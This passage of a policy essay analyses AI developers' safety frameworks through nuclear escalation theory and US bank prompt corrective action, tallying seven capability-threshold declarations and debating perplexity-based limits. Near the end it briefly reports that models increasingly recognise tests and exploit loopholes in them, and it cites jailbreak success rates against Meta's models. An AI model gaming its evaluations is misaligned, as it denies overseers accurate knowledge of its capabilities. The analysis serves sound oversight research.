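Jurors also could not rewrite the law, so they distorted their findings while they waited for Parliament to change it. A developer that dislikes its own rule can admit the crossing and then amend the rule. A required halt may therefore prevent fewer declarations than the death penalty prevented convictions, but it may also produce fewer halts. In Vidmar's two-verdict version, every conviction was for first-degree murder, whereas a company that writes its own policy can declare a crossing without halting.

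Finally, developers face competition, unlike juries. A developer that halts may lose customers and researchers to its rivals, which is why Karnofsky doubted that companies would ever halt alone. Nearly half of Vidmar's mock jurors chose the most serious verdict when they had no milder way to convict. If only a few percent of developers would halt when they had no milder response, his experiment greatly overstates how many halts graduated options could prevent.

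## Graded responses in nuclear strategy and bank supervision

A developer that restricts a model in March may have to decide about the same model again in June, so it matters whether the first restriction makes a stronger one more likely. Nuclear strategists and bank regulators have both studied this problem for decades. Strategists produced most of the theory, but most of the evidence comes from bank regulation, because regulators have closed hundreds of failing banks and no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war.

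### The escalation ladder

The American strategist Herman Kahn set out the best-known escalation ladder in *On Escalation* (1965). Its 44 rungs rise from a quarrel between states to all-out nuclear war, and at each rung leaders decide whether to climb further. Kahn sorted the rungs into seven groups, which he compared to the floors of a department store, each with its own range of options (reproduced in Baloogan Campaign Wiki, *Kahn's Escalation Ladder*). He meant the ladder as an aid to thinking and did not expect every crisis to follow it, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022). Leaders are especially likely to climb when staying put looks riskier than escalating.

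The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *Arms and Influence* (1966) how a step toward nuclear war can put pressure on an opponent even if nobody would deliberately take the last step. Each step raises the chance that events will get out of control, and the opponent may back down to escape that shared risk.

Schelling also saw how an opponent could defeat a threat by moving gradually. A child whose parents forbid him to go into the water sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, and no single move seems worth a punishment. AI developers have the same difficulty when each model is only slightly more capable than the last, because no release stands out as the one to stop. A capability threshold defines in advance how much capability is too much.

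### Massive retaliation and flexible response

In the 1950s the United States threatened to answer a Soviet attack on its allies with a huge nuclear strike, a policy known as massive retaliation. Many strategists stopped believing the threat once Soviet weapons could destroy American cities in return. *The Lost Logic of Limited Nuclear Options* describes the resulting choice as "suicide or surrender". The political scientist Robert Osgood argued in 1957 that a credible threat needs means in proportion to the stakes (Arms Control Wonk, 2010).

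Suppose a state would gain 20 from protecting an ally and lose 1,000 in an all-out nuclear war. It will not start that war to save the ally, and its enemy knows this. Schelling's solution is to take a step that only risks all-out war. The state might accept a 1 per cent chance of that war, because the expected loss is only 10. It might also make a limited strike if its losses, including damage from the enemy's reply, came to 15.

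A safety framework whose only response is a halt has the same weakness as massive retaliation, a threat that is hard to believe because carrying it out would badly hurt whoever made it. Karnofsky doubts that companies would ever halt alone, which amounts to doubting that they would accept the harm to themselves when the time came.

Under President Kennedy, the United States pressed its allies to adopt flexible response, and NATO adopted it in 1967. The alliance would first defend itself at the level of force the attacker had chosen, mostly with conventional forces. If that failed, it could deliberately escalate, including by using a few nuclear weapons. The last step was a general nuclear attack. NATO kept the enemy uncertain about when it would move from one step to the next.

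Critics in France and West Germany thought the extra steps weakened the threat. If the Americans were building up the means to fight a long conventional war, they seemed to be planning to avoid a nuclear one, and a Soviet leader might gamble on a war that stayed in Europe. Their objection is close to the off-ramp argument. They feared that allies and enemies would read the lower steps as a sign that the Americans were unwilling to take the top one, just as Williams and Freund feared that a report would not raise the alarm that a pause would.

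History did not settle the dispute, because the Soviet Union never attacked Western Europe under either policy. The limited steps also had a credibility problem. Arms Control Wonk is more skeptical of plans for limited nuclear war than of any others, because ideas that sound reasonable in theory become hard to believe once planners work out the details. A listed response such as "security against state-backed thieves" can fail in the same way if nobody in the company knows how to provide it.

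### Powell's model of limited retaliation

Powell (1989) modeled the case for smaller steps mathematically in *Nuclear Deterrence and the Strategy of Limited Retaliation*. Two states take turns bargaining, each unsure how much the other will endure. A state can inflict limited damage to make its threat of further punishment more believable. In the equilibria, where neither state can do better by changing its strategy alone, states tend to prefer smaller, less destructive options.

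Powell's later book, *Nuclear Deterrence Theory*, explains why restraint can work. An adversary hit by a limited strike still has something to lose and may restrain its reply for fear of losing it, while one hit by an unlimited strike has little reason to hold back. Limited retaliation, unlike massive retaliation and Schelling's shared risk, does not ultimately rest on the threat of an unlimited attack.

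Powell's model supports the honest-declaration argument, since players who would never use a drastic option do use a mild one. It offers less support for removing the halt as an option. In the model, a small strike puts pressure on the other side because more may follow. A thirty-day pause with no stronger response available would impose thirty days' delay and no further pressure.

Several of Powell's assumptions fit a government and a developer better than they fit a developer acting alone, because a developer that limits its own sales has nobody to coerce. His players are opponents who can hurt each other. If a regulator limits a company's sales, the company still has revenue to protect and may fix its safeguards to keep it.

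### Promises and costs already paid

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can show that they mean what they say. They can tie their hands by making a public commitment that will lose them support at home if they break it, or they can sink costs by spending money upfront that they can't recover, for instance on mobilising troops.

A promise to halt increases what a developer would lose by breaking it, while the losses from a partial halt are mostly the same whatever the developer does next. Suppose managers would lose 100 by halting, and expect to lose 40 through accidents and lawsuits if they continue with a dangerous model.

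| What the company has done beforehand | Cost of halting now | Cost of carrying on now | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 40 | Carries on |
| Promised to halt, and would lose 70 by breaking its word | 100 | 110 | Halts |
| Spent 15 on a two-week pause | 100 | 40 | Carries on |
| Promised to halt, but can amend its policy at a cost of 20 | 100 | 60 | Amends the policy and carries on |

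The pause shows outsiders that the company was willing to lose 15 for safety, which may make its warnings more believable. The pause gives the company no new reason to halt, because it cannot get the 15 back whether or not it halts.

In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. A developer that promises to halt runs a similar risk, because it may have to stop over what turns out to be a false alarm. Karnofsky objected to Anthropic's old promise partly for this reason.

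Fearon's model leaves out the last row of the table. In his model, leaders cannot withdraw a commitment before the crisis, but Anthropic rewrote its policy before the conditions for its promised pause were met. Habryka and others criticised the company for this, but it evidently preferred the criticism to a possible halt. A company's commitment therefore binds it only to the extent that critics, staff and regulators punish it for changing the rules.

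A partial halt can both sink costs and tie a company's hands if the company also commits to a condition for resuming. In late November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and the quality of its alignment work. He added that the company would from then on wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). The lost weeks are a sunk cost, and the waiting period ties the company's hands slightly because staff would notice if the company skipped it.

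Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* added two more kinds of signal. Instalment costs fall due over time after the signal, while the signaller pays reducible costs at the start but partly recovers them by following through. In his experiments, all four kinds could improve credibility when the costs were high, but reducible costs could do so even when they were low.

A developer could create a reducible cost by paying in advance for outside reviewers and secure storage that it would need only during a halt. The money would be wasted unless the developer halted, in which case the halt would cost less. Quek did not test companies, but these preparations look like a better use of a small budget than a short pause.

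### Where the nuclear analogy breaks

The top of Kahn's ladder is the disaster everyone wants to avoid, so a nuclear ladder works when leaders stop partway up. In a safety framework, the top step is a halt, and the disaster is at the bottom, where a company carries on with a dangerous model. Critics of graduated options worry that companies will stop at the kind of intermediate steps that nuclear strategists valued.

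Unlike a state, a developer also is not threatening an adversary. When a state escalates, it hurts its opponent or frightens it with a shared risk, and the opponent may give way. Halting does not make a dangerous model safer or scare competitors into being more cautious. The developer's promise can bind only its own future management, which may have different shareholders to please.

A developer that moves to a more severe response also helps its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likens the developers' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each gain 2 if both carry on and 3 if both halt, but a company that halts alone gains nothing while its rival gains 4. Each does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, although both would prefer a joint halt to both carrying on. Amodei and other staff of leading developers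 signed a statement, reported by The Decoder, noting that every company faces pressure not to slow down alone and that the tools to coordinate do not yet exist.

A regulator avoids much of this trouble because it threatens someone who can respond, can bind a company that has changed its mind, and can apply the same rule to every competitor.

### Regulators whose only sanction is drastic

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that a regulator whose only sanction is drastic rarely uses it. If an agency can only revoke a company's licence, the penalty is out of proportion to most offences. Courts and politicians will resist it, workers and customers will suffer from it, and the company can break minor rules without expecting to be punished.

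Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy is a pyramid of sanctions. Officials start with persuasion, and most cases end there. If a company fails to cooperate, officials move up to warning letters, then fines, criminal charges, suspension of its licence and finally revocation. They return to milder measures when it cooperates. Ayres and Braithwaite kept the drastic sanction at the top because companies cooperate at the lower levels partly out of fear of the harsher ones.

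Bank regulators in the United States already had a range of sanctions when the two men wrote, but *Bank Supervision* (GAO, 1991), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the results were poor. Regulators had wide discretion over which action to take and usually worked informally with banks. The auditors sampled 72 cases of banks having trouble meeting minimum capital standards. In about half, the process neither raised the bank's capital nor corrected the underlying cause.

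Ayres and Braithwaite could fairly answer that these regulators were not using a pyramid, since they did not escalate when persuasion failed. But nothing forced them to escalate, and an official who closed a bank had to defend the closure at once, while one who gave the bank another chance might have moved to another job before it failed. Congress responded in 1991 by removing some of the regulators' discretion.

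### Prompt corrective action, step by step

The new law introduced prompt corrective action, a set of compulsory steps for banks that are running short of capital. Capital is roughly the owners' money in a bank, which absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer do. Regulators sort every bank into one of five categories, and GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) gives the limits. Risk-based ratios compare capital with the bank's assets, weighted by risk. The leverage ratio compares Tier 1 capital, the more solid part, with average total assets.

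| Category | Total risk-based capital | Tier 1 risk-based capital | Leverage ratio | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more | No capital restoration plan |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more | No capital restoration plan |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% | The bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital |
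| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% | Stricter measures, which can include dismissing managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | | Regulators must generally close the bank within 90 days |

A bank must pass every capital test to count as adequately capitalised. GAO gives the example of a fast-growing bank that has 9 per cent total risk-based capital and 6 per cent Tier 1 capital but is undercapitalised because its leverage ratio is 3.5 per cent.

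The final step comes quickly once a bank is weak. Tangible equity excludes assets such as goodwill that a bank could not easily sell. A bank with $100 million of assets and $5 million of tangible equity would reach the 2 per cent limit after losing a little over $3 million.

The law makes closure the default but leaves regulators some discretion. They can delay a closure if the bank's main regulator and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits, both agree and record why another course would cost the insurance fund less in the long run. After notice and the chance of a hearing, they can also treat an unsafely run bank as if it were in a lower category, though only the 2 per cent test can make it critically undercapitalised.

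### What happened to 569 banks

The financial crisis that began in 2007 was the first serious test. GAO followed all 569 banks that fell into one of the lowest three categories between January 2006 and September 2010.

| Position by the end of September 2010 | Banks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 270 | 47% |
| Open, but still undercapitalised or on the official list of problem banks | 223 | 39% |
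| Dissolved with little or no loss to the insurance fund | 46 | 8% |
| Open and on neither list | 30 | 5% |

All 270 failures caused losses to the fund, although Congress had created the process largely to prevent such losses. Another 25 banks failed without passing through any of the three categories. As a share of assets, losses to the fund were about the same for banks that had gone through the process as for those that had not. By GAO's count, the crisis caused more than 300 bank failures at a cost of almost $60 billion. The fund fell from a balance of $50.7 billion at the start of 2007 to a deficit of $20.8 billion by the end of 2009.

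That comparison of losses is weaker evidence against the process than it looks. The 25 banks are a small group, and regulators told GAO that early in the crisis some banks ran out of cash before their capital fell far enough to trigger the process. Regulators also said the process had the benefit of encouraging banks to raise money early. The comparison misses this benefit because the 569 exclude any bank that raised money in time to stay out of the lower categories.

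GAO put much of the blame on the use of capital as the trigger. Capital falls after bad loans, weak earnings or poor management have damaged a bank, and by then the bank may be beyond saving. Nearly half of the banks that failed had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less. GAO found that other measures, such as the quality of a bank's loans and how easily it could raise cash, helped to predict failure. The inspectors general who reviewed the process that September found that regulators had applied it properly, but that the speed of the downturn and the process's reliance on capital had limited what it could do (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011).

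More than 80 per cent of the failed banks had been on a watch list, for more than a year on average. Regulators were free to act in that time, but in many cases they took no enforcement action or waited until the last days before the bank failed or the compulsory process began. They often hesitated when they had a choice, whereas they had to act once a bank reached a fixed ratio. The evidence was clearer by then, so the rule may not be the only reason they acted, but the contrast matches what GAO had found in 1991.

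The banking record on compulsory steps is fairly encouraging for the conditional halt rate. Those steps did not let regulators keep weak banks at an intermediate stage indefinitely, although GAO could not say how many of the 270 would have closed anyway because they were insolvent. The record is poor on the amount of harm prevented, because graduated steps can end in closure but reach it too late.

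### What makes a ladder lead upward

Congress stopped officials from deciding when the process starts, how long the final stage can last, and what happens if they cannot agree. Each of these decisions has an equivalent for a developer.

A fixed trigger settles in advance which cases are serious enough to require a response. A company could write a rule that it will restrict access to a model at one test score and stop training at a higher one. It would have to choose the scores before seeing the results. Otherwise it could evade the rule in small steps, like the child in Schelling's example who is told not to go in the water and starts by dipping his feet. A time limit keeps an interim measure from becoming permanent. Under a 90-day limit, a company that released a dangerous model to vetted customers in January would have to show by April that its safeguards worked, or withdraw the model.

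When people disagree about whether a model is safe, the default decides whether the company halts. If a safety committee reviews 100 models, its members might agree that 20 are unsafe and 30 are safe, but disagree about the other 50. The company would then halt 20 models if halting requires agreement, or 70 if continuing does. Some of the extra 50 halts would be unnecessary, and nobody can say beforehand how many, but a company that puts the burden of proof on safety has to accept them. The thirty-day pause described earlier has the opposite default, because it ends on day thirty-one whatever the tests show.

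These features can discourage honest declarations, because a harsh automatic response gives people a reason to keep the measurement from triggering it. Between inspections, American regulators monitor banks largely with figures the banks report themselves. A bank can keep its capital ratio up for a few more months by being slow to write off bad loans, and inspectors visit partly to catch this. A developer that ran its own tests under an automatic halt rule would face the same temptation, so it would need outside testers with access like that METR had in the autumn of 2026.

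Reformers in banking mostly wanted better triggers. GAO surveyed 29 specialists, and 23 favoured changing the process. Their most popular options were to account for each bank's riskiness, to raise the capital ratios so that the steps began earlier, and to add another trigger, such as loan quality. GAO recommended that regulators consider extra triggers but did not propose giving them back their discretion.

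### Altman and Brockman's proposal

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed a series of industry-wide limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

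They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the week before. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, one piece at a time. A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and one that always gives it a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. Lower figures mean a better model, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

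| Feature | US bank law | Altman and Brockman's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | Published capital ratios | A suggested measure, but no figure for the first limit |
| Time limit | Closure within 90 days at the last stage | None |
| Default | Closure, unless two agencies agree on something else | No progress past a limit until the developer has shown its safeguards |
| Who checks | Regulators | Nobody named |
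| Penalty for ignoring the rule | Legal orders and fines | None named |

The default is the strongest part, because a developer that cannot show that it can still monitor its models would have to stay below the next limit, without first having to declare any model dangerous. This avoids some of the pressure that Karnofsky described, because perplexity is a number, and developers would find it harder to sincerely persuade themselves of a convenient answer about it than about whether a model could help a terrorist.

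The proposal lacks most of the rest. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) pointed out that it does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or say what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education writer Stephen Downes (2026) more bluntly called the proposal a fancy way of "saying there are no limits".

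That goes too far if someone other than the developers decides when a limit may rise, since bank regulators also allow exceptions and still close banks. But limits that "evolve" could easily end up rising whenever the leading company is about to reach them. In Fearon's terms, the two men have not yet tied OpenAI's hands, because no one could say which perplexity score would mean they had broken their word. Pachocki did sink a cost by publishing OpenAI's own scores, which he acknowledged gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position.

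A shared limit can address the problem of rivals if it is enforced. In the two-company example above, a company that carries on while the other halts gets 4 instead of 3, so an expected penalty of more than 1 for cheating would make the joint halt stable. With no inspector and no penalty, each company is still tempted to carry on.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which he published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Bank regulators lacked an early signal of that sort.

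Kaplan thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes after pretraining and teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems, so it misses much of what makes models capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

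Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) uses the scores that Pachocki published to compare GPT-4 with GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and differed little in pretraining. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 might therefore have let OpenAI make nearly all of its progress up to late 2025.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure this gap using models with public weights. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open models overall (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). On these figures, a cap on perplexity alone would slow capability gains but not stop them. If the best models gain 10 points a year, they would reach a level 20 points away in two years, or in just under four with perplexity frozen. Ivanov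 warned that the estimate might not apply to the leading companies' models, especially if a cap left the companies no other way to improve them.

The cap might also change where developers put their effort. Kaplan expected it to push them towards more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Developers could also use the time at the limit to find better training methods, then move faster once the limit rose. Bank supervision offers a mild parallel, because a rule based on capital left regulators free to neglect bad loans until capital fell.

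Perplexity scores are also hard to compare between companies, partly because, as Mowshowitz notes, developers split text into pieces differently. Suppose a model assigns a probability of one in four to each of two consecutive pieces, which gives it a perplexity of 4. If its developer joins them into one piece, the model assigns that piece a probability of one in sixteen and its perplexity rises to 16, although its predictions of the text are no worse. Measuring the loss per character would prevent developers from raising perplexity this way. A developer could still choose test passages that its model predicts poorly, unless an outsider held the passages and ran the test.

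These objections apply more to using perplexity alone than to fixed limits in general. Pachocki had already allowed for limits that combined loss with other measurements. Developers could add scores on dangerous tasks, the share of research that AI does unaided, and how often their monitoring catches a model that misbehaves. The limits could be combined on the model of the bank rules, so that a developer would have to stop when it reached any one of them, however well it did on the others.

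## How often intermediate responses and halts have been used

American bank regulators know in advance the capital ratio at which they must act and when they must close a bank. AI developers write their own rules, and most have left themselves far more discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria. Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, based the criteria on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion range from 0 per cent for no mention to 100 per cent for the highest possible standard. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it for consistency.

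Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent, and a company that copied the best text on each criterion from its peers would have scored 54 per cent. The researchers deliberately chose demanding standards, which older industries took decades to develop. They also disclosed that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

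These totals are a poor guide to halts, and the scores on the criterion for putting development on hold are more useful. That criterion makes up only about 3 per cent of the overall score under the study's weights, so a framework with no promise to stop could in principle have scored almost 97 per cent.

| Score for promising to put development on hold | Developers |
|---|---|
| 50% | Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI |
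| 25% | Amazon, G42, Magic, Microsoft, NVIDIA |
| 10% | Google DeepMind, Naver |
| 0% | Cohere |

No company scored above 50 per cent, a score that means important gaps remain. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at its Critical level but did not address withdrawing a model already on sale. Anthropic promised to pause training but used weaker language about models it had released. Meta's rule covered only models that would "uniquely enable" an attack, and xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". METR had found conditions for halting development in eight frameworks, so several companies describe when they would stop without firmly promising to do so.

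Some of these scores are out of date because the researchers assessed Anthropic's policy before the company dropped its required halt, and Meta's framework before Meta rewrote it. They also scored only written policies, not whether companies followed them. For example, xAI had committed to sharing its test results, then released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them.

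### Seven declarations

The table lists threshold declarations developers have made since Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. It includes only each developer's first declaration at each threshold, because later models usually inherit the rating. It leaves out staged releases unless the developer linked them to a threshold.

| Date | Developer and model | Declaration | Response | Did the framework require a halt? | Delay |
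|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule out the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Filters, monitoring and tighter security | No, safeguards were ready | None announced |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Treated as High in biology | Safeguards against biological misuse | No, safeguards were ready | None announced |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Could not rule out High in cybersecurity | Safety training, monitoring and vetted access to advanced abilities | No, safeguards were ready | None announced |
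| April 2026 | Meta, Muse Spark | Could not rule out "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons | Refusals and monitoring of users | No, safeguards were ready | None announced |
| July 2026 | Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | Could not rule out "high risk" in cybersecurity | Refusals and monitoring of users | No, safeguards were ready | None announced |
| August 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | Partial halt | Yes, if safeguards for development were inadequate | Until OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards |
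| November 2026 | Anthropic, no model named | Met the threshold for AI research, based on expected progress | Security research, central logs and more testing | Probably not | None linked to the declaration |

Six of the seven declarations led to intermediate responses and one to a partial halt. None led to a full halt, and no developer withdrew a released model. At least five of the declarations were precautionary. Anthropic and Meta wrote that they could not rule out that their models had crossed the threshold, and OpenAI wrote the same about cybersecurity. For biology, OpenAI wrote that it was "treating" its models as High, which also fits a precautionary declaration.

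In the same five cases, the developer judged its safeguards ready by the time it released the model, so its framework did not require a halt. Anthropic's policy probably did not require a delay in November 2026 either. Astra is the only remaining case in the table in which a framework may have required a halt. The conditional halt rate is zero out of seven, but the frameworks did not require a halt in at least five of those cases.

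Anthropic's training delay of November 2026 might count as a second partial halt, but it is not in the table because Amodei did not present it as a response to the threshold.

### Safeguards prepared in advance

Anthropic had months to prepare for its first declaration, and in October 2024 it published a plan with four layers of protection against misuse. It would vet customers who needed looser safeguards, and use small AI models called classifiers to check prompts and answers in real time. Slower classifiers would analyse conversations afterwards, and staff would patch any jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). Anthropic also planned tighter security, including requiring more than one person to approve access to the model's weights.

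According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7, then its most recent model, did not need these protections. The company built them because it expected that a later model might need them, so it could apply them immediately when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

Anthropic called the step "precautionary and provisional" and said it had not determined whether the model had definitely crossed the threshold. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was unsure how the company distinguished a model that had reached the level from one it treated as if it had, and asked whether the difference meant that Anthropic had technically not broken an earlier commitment. By declaring a threshold reached only as a precaution, a company can thus give the public the protection the threshold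 calls for and still deny that its other duties apply.

OpenAI approached its cybersecurity threshold more publicly. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reported that its models' scores in hacking contests rose from 27 per cent with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 per cent with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. OpenAI rated the November model below the High threshold but expected models to cross it soon. It also rated its next coding model below High, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card*.

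On 5 February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity, though it wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. Fortune (2026) quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, calling it "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. A count based on executives' posts would therefore record a definite crossing, while the company's document describes a precaution. A month later, OpenAI extended the safeguards to a general-purpose model for the first time, according to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

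In these cases, the developers may have seen the thresholds coming and prepared for them, as Karnofsky hoped if-then commitments would lead them to do. Or they may have waited to declare that a model had crossed a threshold until their safeguards were ready, rating borderline models below it in the meantime. Under either explanation, outsiders would see developers declare crossings only when safeguards were ready.

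The developers also decide for themselves when safeguards are ready. None of the twelve frameworks in the SaferAI study scored above 10 per cent for setting measurable targets that safeguards against misuse must meet, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. The best score for outside checks of those safeguards was 25 per cent.

According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, the deployed system refused 98 per cent of requests on one test of biological misuse. Yet in Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), attackers trying to get the original model to break its general content rules succeeded 25.2 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for its successor. Those attacks covered much more than weapons, and Meta ran them without the extra filters it uses in its products. Still, Meta evidently had room to make the original model much harder to trick at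 release.

### Google DeepMind's alerts and other uncounted responses

Google DeepMind relies on early-warning tests, which are meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a threshold. Google DeepMind (2025) describes applying safeguards before a model reaches one of the company's Critical Capability Levels, as part of normal development. An alert can therefore lead to more testing or stronger protection without any declaration, so the table leaves alerts out. In some of these cases, Google DeepMind may well have had doubts that another company would have published as a precautionary declaration.

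Outsiders might not hear that a model has crossed a threshold either. The SaferAI researchers found that, under Google DeepMind's framework, the company "aims" to inform governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses a material risk to public safety. The framework does not commit the company to publishing test results.

In April 2026 the company introduced Tracked Capability Levels in some risk areas. If it uses them as a step below the critical levels, it could place borderline models there instead of in the critical category, much as Mott and Solomon's mock jurors were less likely to reach the more serious finding when they could choose recklessness.

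Other companies have taken similar steps without a threshold. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview because it was concerned about the model's hacking ability. The policy changes Anthropic had published by late May describe thresholds for weapons and AI research but none for cyberattacks, so a threshold does not seem to have prompted this intermediate response, and the company's set of response options did not require it.

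Moonshot, a Chinese developer, instead removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot is not one of the twelve companies METR lists in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and its decision was not a response to a threshold on that list.

These two cases support the objection that developers can improvise a middle option, but they do not show what the companies would otherwise have done. Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview to everyone or kept it in-house. Restricted access replaced something stricter only if Anthropic would otherwise have kept the model in-house.

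Companies limit some releases for reasons unrelated to danger. Meta, like many software companies, tests products on a small percentage of users before a wider launch. It also gave Muse Spark 1.1 to a small group of outside users before releasing it. Such a trial may reveal a safety problem, but companies would often run one even without a safety concern, so counting it as a safety response would inflate the total.

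### Meta before and after it changed its labels

Meta comes closest to providing a comparison of short and long menus of responses, because it changed the actions attached to its risk levels and then declared that levels had been crossed. It published the older version of its framework in February 2025 (Meta, 2025) and replaced it with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in April 2026.

| Risk level | Action in version 1.1 | Action in version 2 |
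|---|---|---|
| Critical | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
| High | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Moderate | "Release" | "Deploy" |

Meta does not appear to have published a "high" or "critical" rating in the fourteen months that version 1.1 was in force. Under version 2, it published two "high" ratings in about three months. It has never declared a model critical. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the new framework and the safety report on Muse Spark on the same day, so Meta probably revised the rules while assessing the first model they would cover.

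The two versions differ less than their labels suggest, so the change supports the honest-declaration argument less than it first appears to. Under version 1.1, staff had to reduce the risk of a high-rated model to moderate, and nothing in the framework stopped Meta from releasing it after that. Under version 2, Meta may continue developing a critical model only once it has completed its risk assessments and shown that its safeguards work. Version 2 therefore still contains a conditional halt, although its label sounds milder.

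Other changes made a public rating more likely. Meta used to reserve its critical level for models that would "uniquely enable" an attack. In version 2, the critical level also covers models whose continued development could "substantially contribute" to one, which is a lower bar, and the high level uses the same wording. Meta now explicitly rates a model on the danger it would pose without safeguards, and has promised to publish the rating and its reasons in a report. Previously, it could have fixed a dangerous model and announced only that the finished product was safe.

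The models had also improved. Muse Spark scored 49.7 per cent on a test of practical virology knowledge, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 49.5 per cent. OpenAI was by then treating its own recent models as High in biology, so Meta would have looked careless for rating a similar model as safe without safeguards.

The pattern is different when companies are compared with one another. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta made all seven declarations, and all three were among the four companies that scored highest for promising to pause development. The table includes no declarations from the eight companies with weaker promises. If the threat of a halt were the main thing that kept developers from making declarations, one would expect more of them from the companies with weaker promises.

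The three companies may have more crossings to declare because they build some of the most capable models. Google DeepMind also builds leading models, but it made one of the weakest promises and has no declaration in the table. Its use of early warnings may explain the lack of declarations. Anthropic and Meta had changed their frameworks before three of the seven declarations, so the scores do not describe the rules they were following for those three.

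### Why the totals fit both arguments

The off-ramp argument and the honest-declaration argument both predict many intermediate responses and few halts, and that is what the table of declarations contains.

Two invented worlds make the problem clearer. In each, developers with a menu make seven declarations and never fully halt.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations with a menu | 7 | 7 |
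| Full halts with a menu | 0 | 0 |
| Declarations if a halt were the only response | 7 | 1 |
| Full halts if a halt were the only response | 3 | 0 |

In World A, the menu prevented three halts and added no declarations. In World B, it prevented no halts and added six declarations. Outsiders can observe only the first two rows, which are the same in both worlds.

Seven cases would also be too few to estimate the conditional halt rate precisely, even if a halt had been due in every one. If each declaration had a one-in-five chance of ending in a halt, the probability of seeing no halts in seven cases would be 21 per cent. With a one-in-three chance, that probability would be about 6 per cent. The cases are also not independent, since the same few executives made most of the decisions and watched what their rivals did.

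Undeclared crossings are a bigger gap. The declaration rate is 50 per cent if developers missed or concealed seven crossings at these thresholds, and 10 per cent if they missed or concealed 63. Bengio and colleagues warn that testing before release has become less reliable because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. Some developers may therefore be unaware of crossings they would have been willing to declare.

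A company can also make a crossing disappear by changing the threshold. According to the SaferAI study, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained them, so anyone counting crossings against it would find none.

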